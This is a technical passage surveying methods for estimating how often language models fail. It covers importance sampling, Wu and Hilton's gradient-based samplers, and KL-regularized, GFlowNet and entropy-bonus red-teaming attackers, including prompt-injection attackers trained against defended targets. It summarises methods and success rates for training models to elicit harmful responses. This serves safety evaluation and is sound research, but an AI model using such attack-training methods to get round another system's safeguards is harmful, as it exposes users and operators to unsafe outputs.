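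Some attackers write several drafts and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution that results. Let F(x) be the chance that a new draft scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If the attacker writes m drafts and no two different drafts can tie, the probability of keeping x is

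F(x)^m − F⁻(x)^m ≈ m F(x)^(m−1) q(x),

where the approximation holds when q(x) is small. With 16 drafts, a prompt with a near-perfect score is 16 times as likely as the attacker's own probability for it, and a prompt with a median score is about 2,000 times less likely. Weights that ignore the selection are therefore 16 times too large for the first prompt and about 2,000 times too small for the second. F has to be estimated by scoring many more drafts. It is simpler to send every draft to the target and keep all the verdicts, if the budget allows.

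The weight is harder to compute when p and q come from models that split text into tokens differently, because it then depends on each model's probability for the text itself. A model can produce the same text through many token sequences, for instance "unhappy" as a single token or as "un" followed by "happy", and the text's probability is the sum over all of them. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

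In practice, people score only the standard split, which the tokenizer produces. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) explains that this split holds most of the probability because language models learn from text split this way. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the sum over all splits and found that ignoring the non-standard ones changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, but by more for text with long, complex words. Even a 0.5% change can matter in a weight. For a prompt with a log-probability of −60, it is 0.3 nats, which is an error of about 35% in the weight. At −200, it is 1 nat, which is a factor of 2.7.

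On the attacker's side, the evaluator can avoid the error completely by counting a failure only if the attacker produced the prompt in its standard split. All other drafts count as non-failures and stay in n. The estimate remains unbiased because the chance of drawing a prompt in its standard split is exactly the probability the model assigns to that split. The reference distribution needs a different solution because, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, the probabilities of the standard splits can add up to less than one. The evaluator can restrict p to standard splits and divide by their total probability, but that total is usually unknown.

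### When p is known only up to a constant

The same difficulty arises when p is a language model restricted to prompts that some filter considers realistic. We can compute a score p̃(x) that is proportional to p(x), but not the constant that would make the scores sum to one. The *self-normalized* estimator gets around this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

μ̃ = Σ yᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = p̃(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

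The unknown constant appears in both sums and cancels. A constant missing from q would cancel too.

A ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, prove that, under mild conditions, the bias for large n is approximately

−(1/n) E[w²(y − μ)],

with the average taken over the attacker's prompts and the weights scaled to average one. In the three-class example this is about 5μ/n, so with 1,000 prompts the estimate is 0.5% too high on average. Its standard error is 13%, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary estimator. The bias is small beside the standard error, and the gap widens as n grows. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), a textbook, explains that the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and the variance only in proportion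 to 1/n.

Averaging many small batches doesn't remove the bias. With ten prompts per batch, about one batch in nine contains no A prompts. The sum of that batch's weights is far too small, so its estimate averages about 7%. These batches alone would make the overall average more than a hundred times too high. The evaluator should pool all the prompts first, then divide the weighted failures by the total weight once.

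The support condition is also stricter for the self-normalized estimator. Its denominator has to represent all of p, so q must be positive wherever p is, whether or not the prompt fails. Suppose the attacker in the example stops writing A prompts. The ordinary estimator improves, because no samples go to prompts that can't fail. The self-normalized estimator converges to 6 × 10⁻⁵/0.0011, or 5.5%, which is the failure rate among B and C prompts alone and about 900 times too high. This error is a risk in red-teaming because a good attacker rarely writes ordinary prompts.

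The self-normalized estimator's precision is limited even with the best possible q. Owen shows that for a rare event, the best q produces the event in half of its draws. The relative error is then about 2/√n, so reducing it to 10% takes at least 400 prompts. The ordinary estimator has no such limit if the target's responses are deterministic.

### Wu and Hilton's two samplers

Wu and Hilton first demonstrated this approach on language models, and Parulekar and Liu credit them with introducing importance sampling over a model's inputs. Their experiments use a simple kind of failure, in which the model's most likely next token on a random input is a particular target token. For each combination of eight synthetic input distributions and three model sizes, they usually tested 256 target tokens with failure probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimate was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model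 calls, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

Both samplers tilt p, multiplying it by a factor that grows with a score. A tilted distribution raises the average score as much as possible for a given departure from p, as measured by KL(q‖p). The scores are based on the target token's *logit*, the number the model assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives each position i in the input its own distribution,

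qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T),

where sᵢ(xᵢ) approximates how much token xᵢ at that position raises the target's logit. The parameter T controls the tilt, and a smaller T moves q further from p. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set all scores to zero, so that q equals p.
2. Draw 256 inputs from q and run the model on them.
3. Compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the input. This gives a linear approximation to the effect of placing any given token at any given position. Average it over the 256 inputs.
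4. Update the scores with a running average in which each older batch counts 0.9 times as much as the next.
5. Compute the average of yp/q for the batch, using the q that produced it. Then return to step 2 with the new scores.

Because q treats the positions independently, computing it only requires rescaling a list of token probabilities at each position. The final estimate is the average over all 256 batches. It is unbiased even though q keeps changing, because each batch comes from a distribution that was fixed before the batch was drawn.

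ITGIS can't express a preference for combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no choice of independent distributions will favor matching pairs in general. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input by the target's logit M(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly or easily compute its constant, so MHIS explores it with a random walk:

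1. Start from an input x drawn from p.
2. Choose a position at random and compute the gradient there.
3. Propose a replacement token, favoring tokens that are likely under p and that the gradient predicts will raise the logit. Call the new input x′.
4. Compute r = q(x′)φ(x | x′) / (q(x)φ(x′ | x)), where φ is the probability of proposing one input from the other. The unknown constant cancels. Move to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above one, and otherwise stay at x.
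5. Repeat. Discard the early steps, when the walk still depends on where it started, and use the rest as samples from q.

Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, and kept the next 2,048. This gave 65,536 samples, but including the discarded steps, the walks used one and a half times the nominal budget.

The weight p(x)/q(x) equals Z exp(−M(x)/T), where Z is the unknown constant. MHIS estimates Z from the same samples, which gives

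μ̃ = Σ yᵢ exp(−M(xᵢ)/T) / Σ exp(−M(xᵢ)/T).

This estimator is self-normalized, so the walk has to visit enough ordinary inputs to estimate the denominator accurately. Wu and Hilton found that the method of estimating Z made little difference and that most of the error came from other steps.

### How well they worked

Wu and Hilton compared the samplers with two methods that run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or logits, and extrapolate to the rare event without searching for failures. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation vector into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across samples, turning 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Wu and Hilton also scored the best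 constant guess as a stand-in for plain sampling.

The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and a perfect estimate scores zero.

| Model | Constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
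| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods at every model size. ITGIS was best on the one-layer model, and MHIS was best on the two larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens. They developed the methods on four of the distributions, then tested them unchanged on the other four and got similar results.

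The losses behind these averages vary widely with the kind of input. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for inputs that pair letters with words that begin with them, while ITGIS had a loss of 2.30, hardly better than a constant guess. With Spanish tokens, ITGIS had the lower loss, 1.66 against 2.19 for MHIS. On random hexadecimal characters, neither method was much better than guessing.

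Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which are easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, these errors mean that MHIS is typically off by a factor of about 5, ITGIS by about 7 and the constant guess by about 14. MHIS estimates are therefore usually accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁶, but not from 3 × 10⁻⁸.

These figures are also more favorable than an evaluator could expect in practice, because they depend on calibration against known probabilities. Someone estimating the probability of a single unknown failure wouldn't have these. The raw estimates were often zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss. They fitted these constants separately for each method and distribution, using the true probabilities of the other tokens but not the one being scored. They also chose T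 using 100 somewhat more common tokens whose probabilities they knew.

### Can any attack be converted?

Wu and Hilton argue that any red-teaming method can be turned into an importance sampling method if the ratios p(x)/q(x) can be computed. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that such methods typically have to learn an additional distribution to sample from. Their method avoids this by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting the budget toward partial texts that look likely to end in the rare event. A red-teamer, however, has already built an attacker and could use it both to find failures and to estimate their probability.

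The proof of unbiasedness supports the claim, since it doesn't assume anything about how the attacker works or require failures to be single tokens (y can be a judge's verdict on a response of any length). But the condition about ratios excludes many attacks. Wu and Hilton's example is MHIS, which they adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The original attack is an optimizer that looks for a prompt that works, and the probability that it ends at any particular prompt is unknown. To get usable ratios, Wu and Hilton had to replace the optimizer with a random walk that still uses gradients but is designed to sample prompts from a distribution with a known formula.

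The conversion also relied on the tokens being independent under p, so that changing one token multiplies p(x) by a single factor, pᵢ(x′ᵢ)/pᵢ(xᵢ). If p were a language model, the change would also affect the probability of every later token, and each step of the walk would require running the model again. Wu and Hilton suggest using a language model for p in future work and expect that some of their methods would need to be adapted.

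An estimate may not be useful even when the ratios can be computed. Attackers trained only to maximize their success tend to produce one highly successful prompt over and over, as *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes. If users write that prompt with probability 10⁻³⁰, the estimate will be about 10⁻³⁰ in nearly every run, even if other failures make μ as high as 10⁻⁴. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because the attacker would very rarely write a different prompt, which would receive an enormous weight. *Stable-GFlowNet* instead trains the attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, which keeps them varied. But the weights could still vary widely if the reward measures only harmfulness and not how often users write each prompt.

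Finally, importance sampling can only count failures that the attacker finds. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code, and fails if the output is one chosen code. Finding an input that produces that code is computationally infeasible, so an attacker would find no failures and the estimate would be zero. But the codes behave as if they were random, so we can calculate without any search that the probability of failure is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

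## KL-regularized attackers and the distribution of failing prompts

Reweighting works with any attacker that can write every failing prompt, but a precise estimate of μ may take a hundred prompts from one attacker and millions from another. Red-teamers usually train attackers to cause as many failures as possible. To estimate μ, an evaluator needs an attacker that also produces the different failures in about the same proportions as users do. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a standard way to train language models, produces such an attacker. In practice, training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and the penalty usually keeps the attacker close to a model that wasn't fitted to user prompts.

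### The ideal attacker

Suppose the target always gives the same response to the same prompt. The ideal attacker then samples from the failure posterior,

p_S(x) = p(x)/μ if x is in S, and 0 otherwise.

The distribution of failing prompts, p_S, is the reference distribution p restricted to failing prompts and rescaled to sum to one. If the attacker samples from p_S, every prompt causes a failure and has the weight p(x)/p_S(x) = μ, so the estimate equals the failure probability μ after a single prompt and has zero variance.

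A success rate of 100% doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an attacker always succeeds against the earlier target, whose failures are half insults and half leaks, and that within each kind its prompts have the same relative frequencies as users' prompts. If its prompts produce insults and leaks equally often, one prompt is enough. If they produce 90% insults and 10% leaks, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 180 prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand produces a leak, it takes about 25,000.

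*Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020), a paper on engineering reliability, points out that the formula for the ideal distribution contains the unknown μ. If we could compute p_S(x) for a single failing prompt, we could divide p(x) by it and get μ without more sampling. Drawing prompts from p_S without knowing their probabilities wouldn't help, because the weights would all be equal but unknown. Engineers therefore look for the best approximation to p_S within a family of distributions whose probabilities they can compute. For text, the natural family is the set of distributions an attacker model can learn.

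### When responses are random

When responses are random, a prompt x causes a failure with probability f(x), and the failure posterior is no longer ideal. If the attacker sends each prompt once, the average square of a term in the estimate is

Σ q(x) f(x) (p(x)/q(x))² = Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x).

The variance per prompt is this sum minus μ², and μ² doesn't depend on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least (Σ p(x)√f(x))². It reaches this minimum when

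q(x) ∝ p(x)√f(x).

*Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) proves a general version of this result and applies it to wind turbine reliability. If f(x) is always 0 or 1, then √f(x) = f(x), and the formula gives the failure posterior again.

Compared with the failure posterior, the square root shifts probability toward prompts that seldom fail. Of two equally common prompts, one that fails 1% of the time gets a tenth of the probability of one that always fails, instead of a hundredth. This is why the best attacker in the three-class example wrote 59% B prompts and 41% C prompts. An attacker that followed the failure posterior would write 17% B prompts and 83% C prompts, and the estimate's variance would be 2.4 times higher.

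The difference matters more if ordinary prompts can fail too. Suppose that class A prompts, which make up nearly all user traffic, fail once in 100,000 times instead of never. This raises μ from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁵. Under the failure posterior, 14% of the attacker's prompts now come from class A, but these almost never fail, so nearly every run of 1,000 prompts misses a seventh of μ. The variance equals that of plain sampling, as it does whenever every prompt has some chance of failing. Even the best attacker, which would write 95% class A prompts, would have a variance only about six times lower than plain sampling. If failures are spread thinly over ordinary prompts, no choice of prompts will reduce the variance much.

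An attacker that steered the responses as well as the prompts could sample pairs of prompts and responses from p_S, which would bring the variance back to zero. Angell and colleagues steer the responses with their unsafe copy of the target. They describe the main challenge as designing a copy that produces the same harmful behaviors as the target. Their method also requires access to the target's internal activations, which an evaluator of a closed model doesn't have.

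An evaluator can also send each prompt several times, much as *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) runs a simulator several times at each input. With k responses per prompt, the ideal q is proportional to p(x)√(f(x)² + f(x)(1 − f(x))/k), which approaches the failure posterior as k grows. But for a fixed number of queries to the target, repeating prompts never lowers the variance, whatever q is, because a repeat samples only the randomness in the responses, while a new prompt also samples the randomness in the prompts. Repeats make sense only if writing and scoring a prompt takes more compute than querying the target.

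All of this requires knowing f. Chen and Choe estimate f from a pilot sample by regression, draw the remaining inputs from the approximate optimum, and pool the two samples. If the regression model has the right form, the best pilot size grows in proportion to n^(2/3), so the pilot's share of the budget shrinks as n grows. Red-teamers more often let the attacker learn directly from the judge's scores.

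### The optimum under a KL penalty

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Here an action is a whole prompt, and the reward r(x) depends on how the judge scores the target's response. An attacker that maximizes only the average reward should write the single highest-reward prompt every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that better exploration doesn't solve this, because putting all the probability on the highest-reward text maximizes the objective.

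The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from some other distribution. Suppose for now that this is the reference distribution p. The attacker then maximizes

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(q) = −β Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ).

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β), makes it one. Call the result q*:

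q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z.

The objective then becomes

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same short proof. The result is the tilted form that Wu and Hilton chose for their samplers, reached here by training. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian inference, with p as the prior and the reward as the evidence. (J can also serve as a lower bound on μ, which the next section covers.)

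### Choosing the reward and β

The simplest reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the target is deterministic, q* multiplies the probability of every failing prompt by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling. The odds that the attacker's prompt fails are therefore e^(1/β) times the odds for a user's prompt. At μ = 10⁻⁶, half of the attacker's prompts fail when e^(1/β) is about a million, so β = 1/ln(10⁶) ≈ 0.072. Every failing prompt then has a weight of 2μ, and the estimate is 2μ times the fraction of sampled prompts that fail. Only the number of failures is random, and 100 prompts are enough for a relative error of 10%.

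| β | Share of attacker's prompts that fail | Prompts needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027% | 37 million |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 670,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 4,500 |
| 0.0724 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 1 |

The change is steep, so a β chosen from experience with one target may be useless for a safer one. We can set β without knowing μ by lowering it until about half of the prompts fail. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) uses a method that could do this automatically. It sets a threshold for the average harmfulness score and adjusts the score's weight in the objective during training until the attacker meets the threshold. Raising that weight has the same effect on the optimum as lowering β.

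In theory, a smaller β is always better for a deterministic target with this reward, because q* gets closer to p_S. With graded scores, however, a small β can be harmful. Zhao and colleagues argue that a harmfulness score of 0.96 is hardly worth more than one of 0.83. If the attacker's reward is the raw score, the optimum at β = 0.072 boosts the higher-scoring prompt six times as much as the other. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 440,000, so the attacker strongly favors prompts based on tiny score differences that may only reflect the judge's errors. Converting the scores to yes or no before training avoids the problem.

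Random responses cause a similar distortion even with a yes-or-no verdict. The average reward for a prompt is then f(x), so the optimum is proportional to p(x) exp(f(x)/β). At β = 0.072, a prompt that always fails gets a thousand times the boost of one that fails half the time. Ideally the factor would be √2. Using ln f(x) as the reward fixes this, because

p(x) exp(ln f(x)/β) = p(x) f(x)^(1/β).

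With β = 1 this is the failure posterior. With β = 2 it is p(x)√f(x), the ideal attacker for one response per prompt.

Computing ln f(x) is difficult because a single response gives a verdict of 0 or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) avoids sampling by defining the failure as an exact string. The reward is the log-probability that the target model assigns to this string after the prompt, which can be read directly from the model. This method works only when the failure is one specific text and the target's probabilities are available.

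Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, train against targets that return only text, and replace f(x) with a judge's score between 0 and 1 for a single response. Their objective otherwise matches the one for the failure posterior, with β = 1. But this substitution can greatly change the optimum. Suppose the judge gives 0.99 to every failure and 0.01 to every harmless response. Failures are then weighted only 99 times as heavily as harmless responses, and with μ = 10⁻⁶ the optimal attacker would succeed about once in 10,000 prompts. For it to succeed at least half the time with β = 1, the scores of harmless responses would need to be about one in a million or lower. Lowering β to about a third would also raise the success rate to one half. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem because they stop training at the first successful attack. They found that stopping early kept the attacker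 from degenerating, but it may also leave the final q far from the posterior.

### Why training falls short of the optimum

When failures are rare, the attacker has almost nothing to learn from at first. If it starts as a copy of p and μ is 10⁻⁶, one prompt in a million will produce a failure on average. With batches of 1,000 prompts, about 999 batches in 1,000 will contain no failures.

Once the attacker has found some failures, it gains little by looking for other kinds. Since J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*), training minimizes the reverse KL divergence from q*. Suppose β is 0.072, half of the optimal attacker's prompts fail, and the failures fall into two equally common kinds. An attacker that drops one kind entirely but is otherwise optimal lowers J by only β ln(4/3), or about 0.02, when each failure earns 1. Its estimate of μ, however, would be half the true value. For two equally common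 kinds, the loss in J is always less than β ln 2, so it is small whenever the penalty is weak.

RL algorithms can add to the problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports that a policy trained with the widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) concentrates its probability on the first solution it finds and stops exploring others. The paper attributes this to the reverse divergence and proposes approximating the forward one, which is closely related to the cross-entropy method. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximizing the average reward, and says that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning.

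GRPO also changes the effective β. The attacker writes several prompts for the same task, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division rescales the reward but not the penalty, so the effective β is the stated β times the standard deviation. With yes-or-no rewards, that is half the stated β when 50% of the prompts succeed and about a tenth of it when 99% do. The formula for q* with the stated β therefore no longer gives the distribution that training moves toward.

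Even perfect training might not reach q*, because posteriors like it can lie outside the set of distributions a language model can express, as Korbak and colleagues note. For example, suppose a target fails only if the number of words in the prompt is prime. Users' failing prompts are then ordinary prompts with a prime number of words, and the attacker would have to plan the length of each prompt from the first word.

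None of this biases the estimate as long as the attacker can still write every failing prompt, but it makes the weights more uneven.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the optimum itself often concentrates on few solutions under common settings such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers. The formula for q* shows why. If two prompts earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same at the optimum as in the penalty's reference distribution, however small β is, so a prompt that was a thousand times more likely than the other before training is still a thousand times more likely at the optimum. This is a defect if the goal is a varied collection of answers, but it is exactly right for estimating μ, provided that the penalty's reference is p.

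### What the penalty refers to

In published attackers, the KL penalty generally measures divergence from a language model that was convenient to train from. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* introduced the RL approach in 2022 with a penalty for moving away from the attacker's own starting point, a language model already fine-tuned on questions that made the chatbot give offensive replies. The penalty was meant to stop the attacker from settling on a single question.

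It only partly succeeded. Questions from the untrained model drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, and the attacker with the weakest penalty raised this to over 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The reward may have contributed to this repetition. It was −ln(1 − s), where s is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, and this grows without limit as s approaches 1. The loss gave the penalty a weight of 0.3 and the reward 0.7, so β ≈ 0.43. If two questions were equally likely under the untrained model, the optimal attacker would ask one with s = 0.99 about 215 times as often as one with s = 0.9.

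Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used GPT-2, a small pretrained model from 2019, as both the starting point and the reference of the penalty, to keep the prompts close to natural language. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) penalizes distance from a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with its refusals removed. Lochab and colleagues use the untrained attacker, and Li and colleagues use the target model itself in their derivation. Any of these could serve as p if we assume that users write as the model does. But nobody fitted these models to user prompts, and a model without refusals seems especially unlikely to write like the general public, because it readily writes harmful requests.

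The estimate stays valid when the penalty refers to some other distribution, p_ref, since p still appears in the weights. With a reward of 1 for failures, the weight of a failing prompt is

p(x)/q*(x) = (p(x)/p_ref(x)) × Z exp(−1/β),

where Z is now computed with p_ref. The weights vary exactly as much as the ratio of the two distributions does over the failing prompts.

Suppose half of the failures in ordinary use come from misspelled prompts, and the pretrained model gives such prompts a hundredth of their true probability. Of 1,000 attacker prompts, 500 cause failures, but only about five of those are misspelled, and these five contribute half of the estimate. The relative error is about 22%. If the KL penalty used p as its reference distribution, the error would be 3%. If an evaluator already has a fitted model of user prompts for computing the weights, using it in the penalty too is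 an obvious improvement.

The reference can also change during training. Li and colleagues train the attacker over several rounds of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse prompts to approximately optimize a KL-penalized objective. Each round uses the current attacker as the reference. If every round reached its optimum, T rounds would multiply the starting distribution by exp(r(x)/β) T times, which is the same as one round with β/T. For example, five rounds at β = 1 would tilt the attacker as far as one round at β = 0.2.

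### Rewarding likely prompts

Another way to keep an attacker realistic is to reward it for writing likely prompts. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ASTPrompter* that likely prompts matter more because they can come up in harmless use. They add the prompt's average log-probability per token under the target model to the reward for unsafe text. On Llama-3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 5.1 times as often as earlier methods, with prompts that were 2.1 times more likely. They also varied the weight of the likelihood term and found a trade-off between attack success and prompt likelihood.

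This sounds close to a KL penalty, but it is only half of one. The penalty can be split into two parts:

−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln p(x) − Σ q(x) ln q(x).

The left-hand sum rewards likely prompts. The other part, including its minus sign, is the *entropy* of q, which is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many prompts. Without the entropy term, the best attacker would write only the most likely failing prompt. If one failing prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹² and a million others have 10⁻¹⁵ each, the most likely one accounts for 0.1% of the failures that users encounter.

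Adding a likelihood reward to a full KL penalty makes the attacker favor likely prompts too strongly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proves that adding this reward is equivalent to changing the temperature of the reference distribution. If the reward has the same weight as the penalty, the optimum is proportional to p(x)² exp(r(x)/β). In the example, half of the attacker's failures would then be copies of the one prompt that contributes 0.1% of μ.

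Averaging log-probabilities over tokens adds a separate distortion. A 10-token prompt and a 40-token prompt that both average −3 per token earn the same likelihood reward, although their probabilities are about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁵². An evaluator should instead sum the log-probabilities over the whole prompt.

### Diversity bonuses and GFlowNets

Hong and colleagues tried to prevent repetition more directly. They found that a stronger KL penalty made the prompts more varied but much less effective. They therefore kept the penalty and added an entropy bonus with weight λ and a reward for prompts that differ in both wording and meaning from everything the attacker has already written. Their attacker produced more varied prompts than earlier RL methods and caused at least as many toxic responses.

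The entropy bonus changes the optimum to

q(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ)) exp(r(x)/(β+λ)).

This flattens the reference distribution, the opposite of what a likelihood reward does. With λ = β, the optimum uses the square root of p_ref in place of p_ref. Even if p_ref = p, two failing prompts with probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ would have importance weights that differ by a factor of 100,000. A novelty reward has no fixed optimum, because what counts as novel changes with every prompt.

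Neither bonus invalidates the estimate, because the proof of unbiasedness doesn't depend on why the attacker samples some prompts more often than others. A bonus can lower the variance if it leads the attacker to sample a kind of failure that users encounter and that it would otherwise have undersampled, but it can raise the variance if it leads the attacker to sample prompts that nobody writes.

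*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, build diversity into the goal itself by training a model to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward R(x). *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied them to red-teaming after finding that RL attackers collapsed or failed to find effective attacks even with explicit terms for novelty and diversity. A common training loss is

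(ln Z + ln q(x) − ln R(x))²,

where Z is a learned estimate of the sum of R over all prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt exactly when q(x) = R(x)/Z.

*Stable-GFlowNet* found that errors in Z made training unstable. It compares pairs of prompts and penalizes the difference between ln(q(x₁)/q(x₂)) and ln(R(x₁)/R(x₂)), so Z cancels. Along with two changes to handle noisy rewards and gibberish, this raised the number of distinct attacks from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92%.

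*Stable-GFlowNet* rejects the common practice of multiplying the reward by a power of a reference model's probability, on the ground that this distorts the distribution the attacker should learn. It gives zero reward to prompts whose least likely tokens are too improbable, and otherwise ignores how likely a prompt is. Estimation, however, requires weighting the reward by the prompt's probability. With R(x) = p(x)f(x), the target distribution is the failure posterior, and the normalizing constant Z equals μ. With R(x) = p(x)√f(x), the target is the ideal attacker for random responses. The cut-off for improbable tokens would also have to be removed, since it gives no reward for finding failures caused by typos and rare words.

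The loss reaches zero only if the attacker matches the target distribution everywhere, but it can be close to zero even if the attacker almost never produces one kind of failure. This is because the theory averages the loss over prompts that the attacker writes. If that kind of failure makes up a trillionth of its output, the mismatch there hardly affects the average. *Stable-GFlowNet* trains the attacker on stored high-reward prompts from earlier in the run, which helps it keep producing failures it has already found but doesn't introduce new kinds.

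### Whether q stays computable

Most of these attackers are single language models after training, so anyone with the model can compute q(x). The exceptions come from how prompts are sampled, filtered and collected. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* sampled with top-p truncation at 0.95 and discarded invalid and duplicate questions, all of which change q. Hong and colleagues measured success over all the prompts generated during training. Reweighting those prompts requires the probability of each one under the attacker as it was when it generated that prompt. These probabilities are easy to save during training but usually impossible to reconstruct later.

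Li and colleagues use two kinds of attacker, and only the first lets an evaluator compute a prompt's probability exactly. When DPO kept producing prompts that asked the target to repeat the desired text, they trained a series of attackers, each penalized for prompts that the earlier ones were likely to write. The final attacker is a weighted mixture of the series, so the evaluator can score a prompt once under each model and take the weighted average of the probabilities. For failures described in words, such as a particular wrong answer to a question, one model writes a possible response and another writes a prompt to bring it about. The prompt's probability is then a sum over all the responses the first model might have written, which can't be computed exactly.

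| Attacker | What it is rewarded for | Reference of the penalty | Is q computable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* | −ln(1 − classifier score) | Its own starting point | Only after correcting for truncation, filtering and removed duplicates |
| Hong and colleagues | Toxicity, entropy and novelty | GPT-2 | Yes, if probabilities are saved during training |
| Hardy and colleagues | Unsafe text and likely prompts | Target model, through the reward | Yes |
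| Lochab and colleagues | Log of the judge's score | Its own starting point | Yes, with one attacker per harmful behavior |
| Li and colleagues | Log-probability of a chosen text | Target model in the derivation, current attacker in training | Yes for exact texts, no for failures described in words |
| Zhao and colleagues | Diversity, once harmfulness passes a threshold | A fixed reference model | Yes, if probabilities are saved during training |
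| *Stable-GFlowNet* | Toxicity | None, but a cut-off for improbable tokens | Yes |

### The case for dropping the penalty

Some red-teamers now leave out the reference. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the target reads. Nearly every attempt fails against a well-defended target. They report that GRPO with its usual KL penalty then overfits to the few successes and stops exploring before it finds an attack that works broadly. They argue that the entropy term in the penalty isn't enough to prevent this.

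Yin and colleagues therefore drop the term that ties the attacker to a reference model and keep only the entropy bonus. The bonus gets stronger when successes are rare and switches off when entropy is high enough, because too much entropy turns the prompts into gibberish. They also give rare successes more weight in training. Against a defended 8-billion-parameter model, the average success rate per attempt rose from 5% with standard GRPO to 87%. Without the entropy bonus it was 9%, and without the extra weight on successes it was 57%. These comparisons don't include a version that restores the reference-model term and keeps the other changes, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removing it. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a later study of prompt injection against frontier models, also replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

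Outside red-teaming, however, a KL penalty can evidently help exploration in some tasks, perhaps those where the model often succeeds from the start. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained models to write database queries and found that without a KL penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low. A small penalty, phased out by step 80, slowed the fall and let accuracy keep improving.

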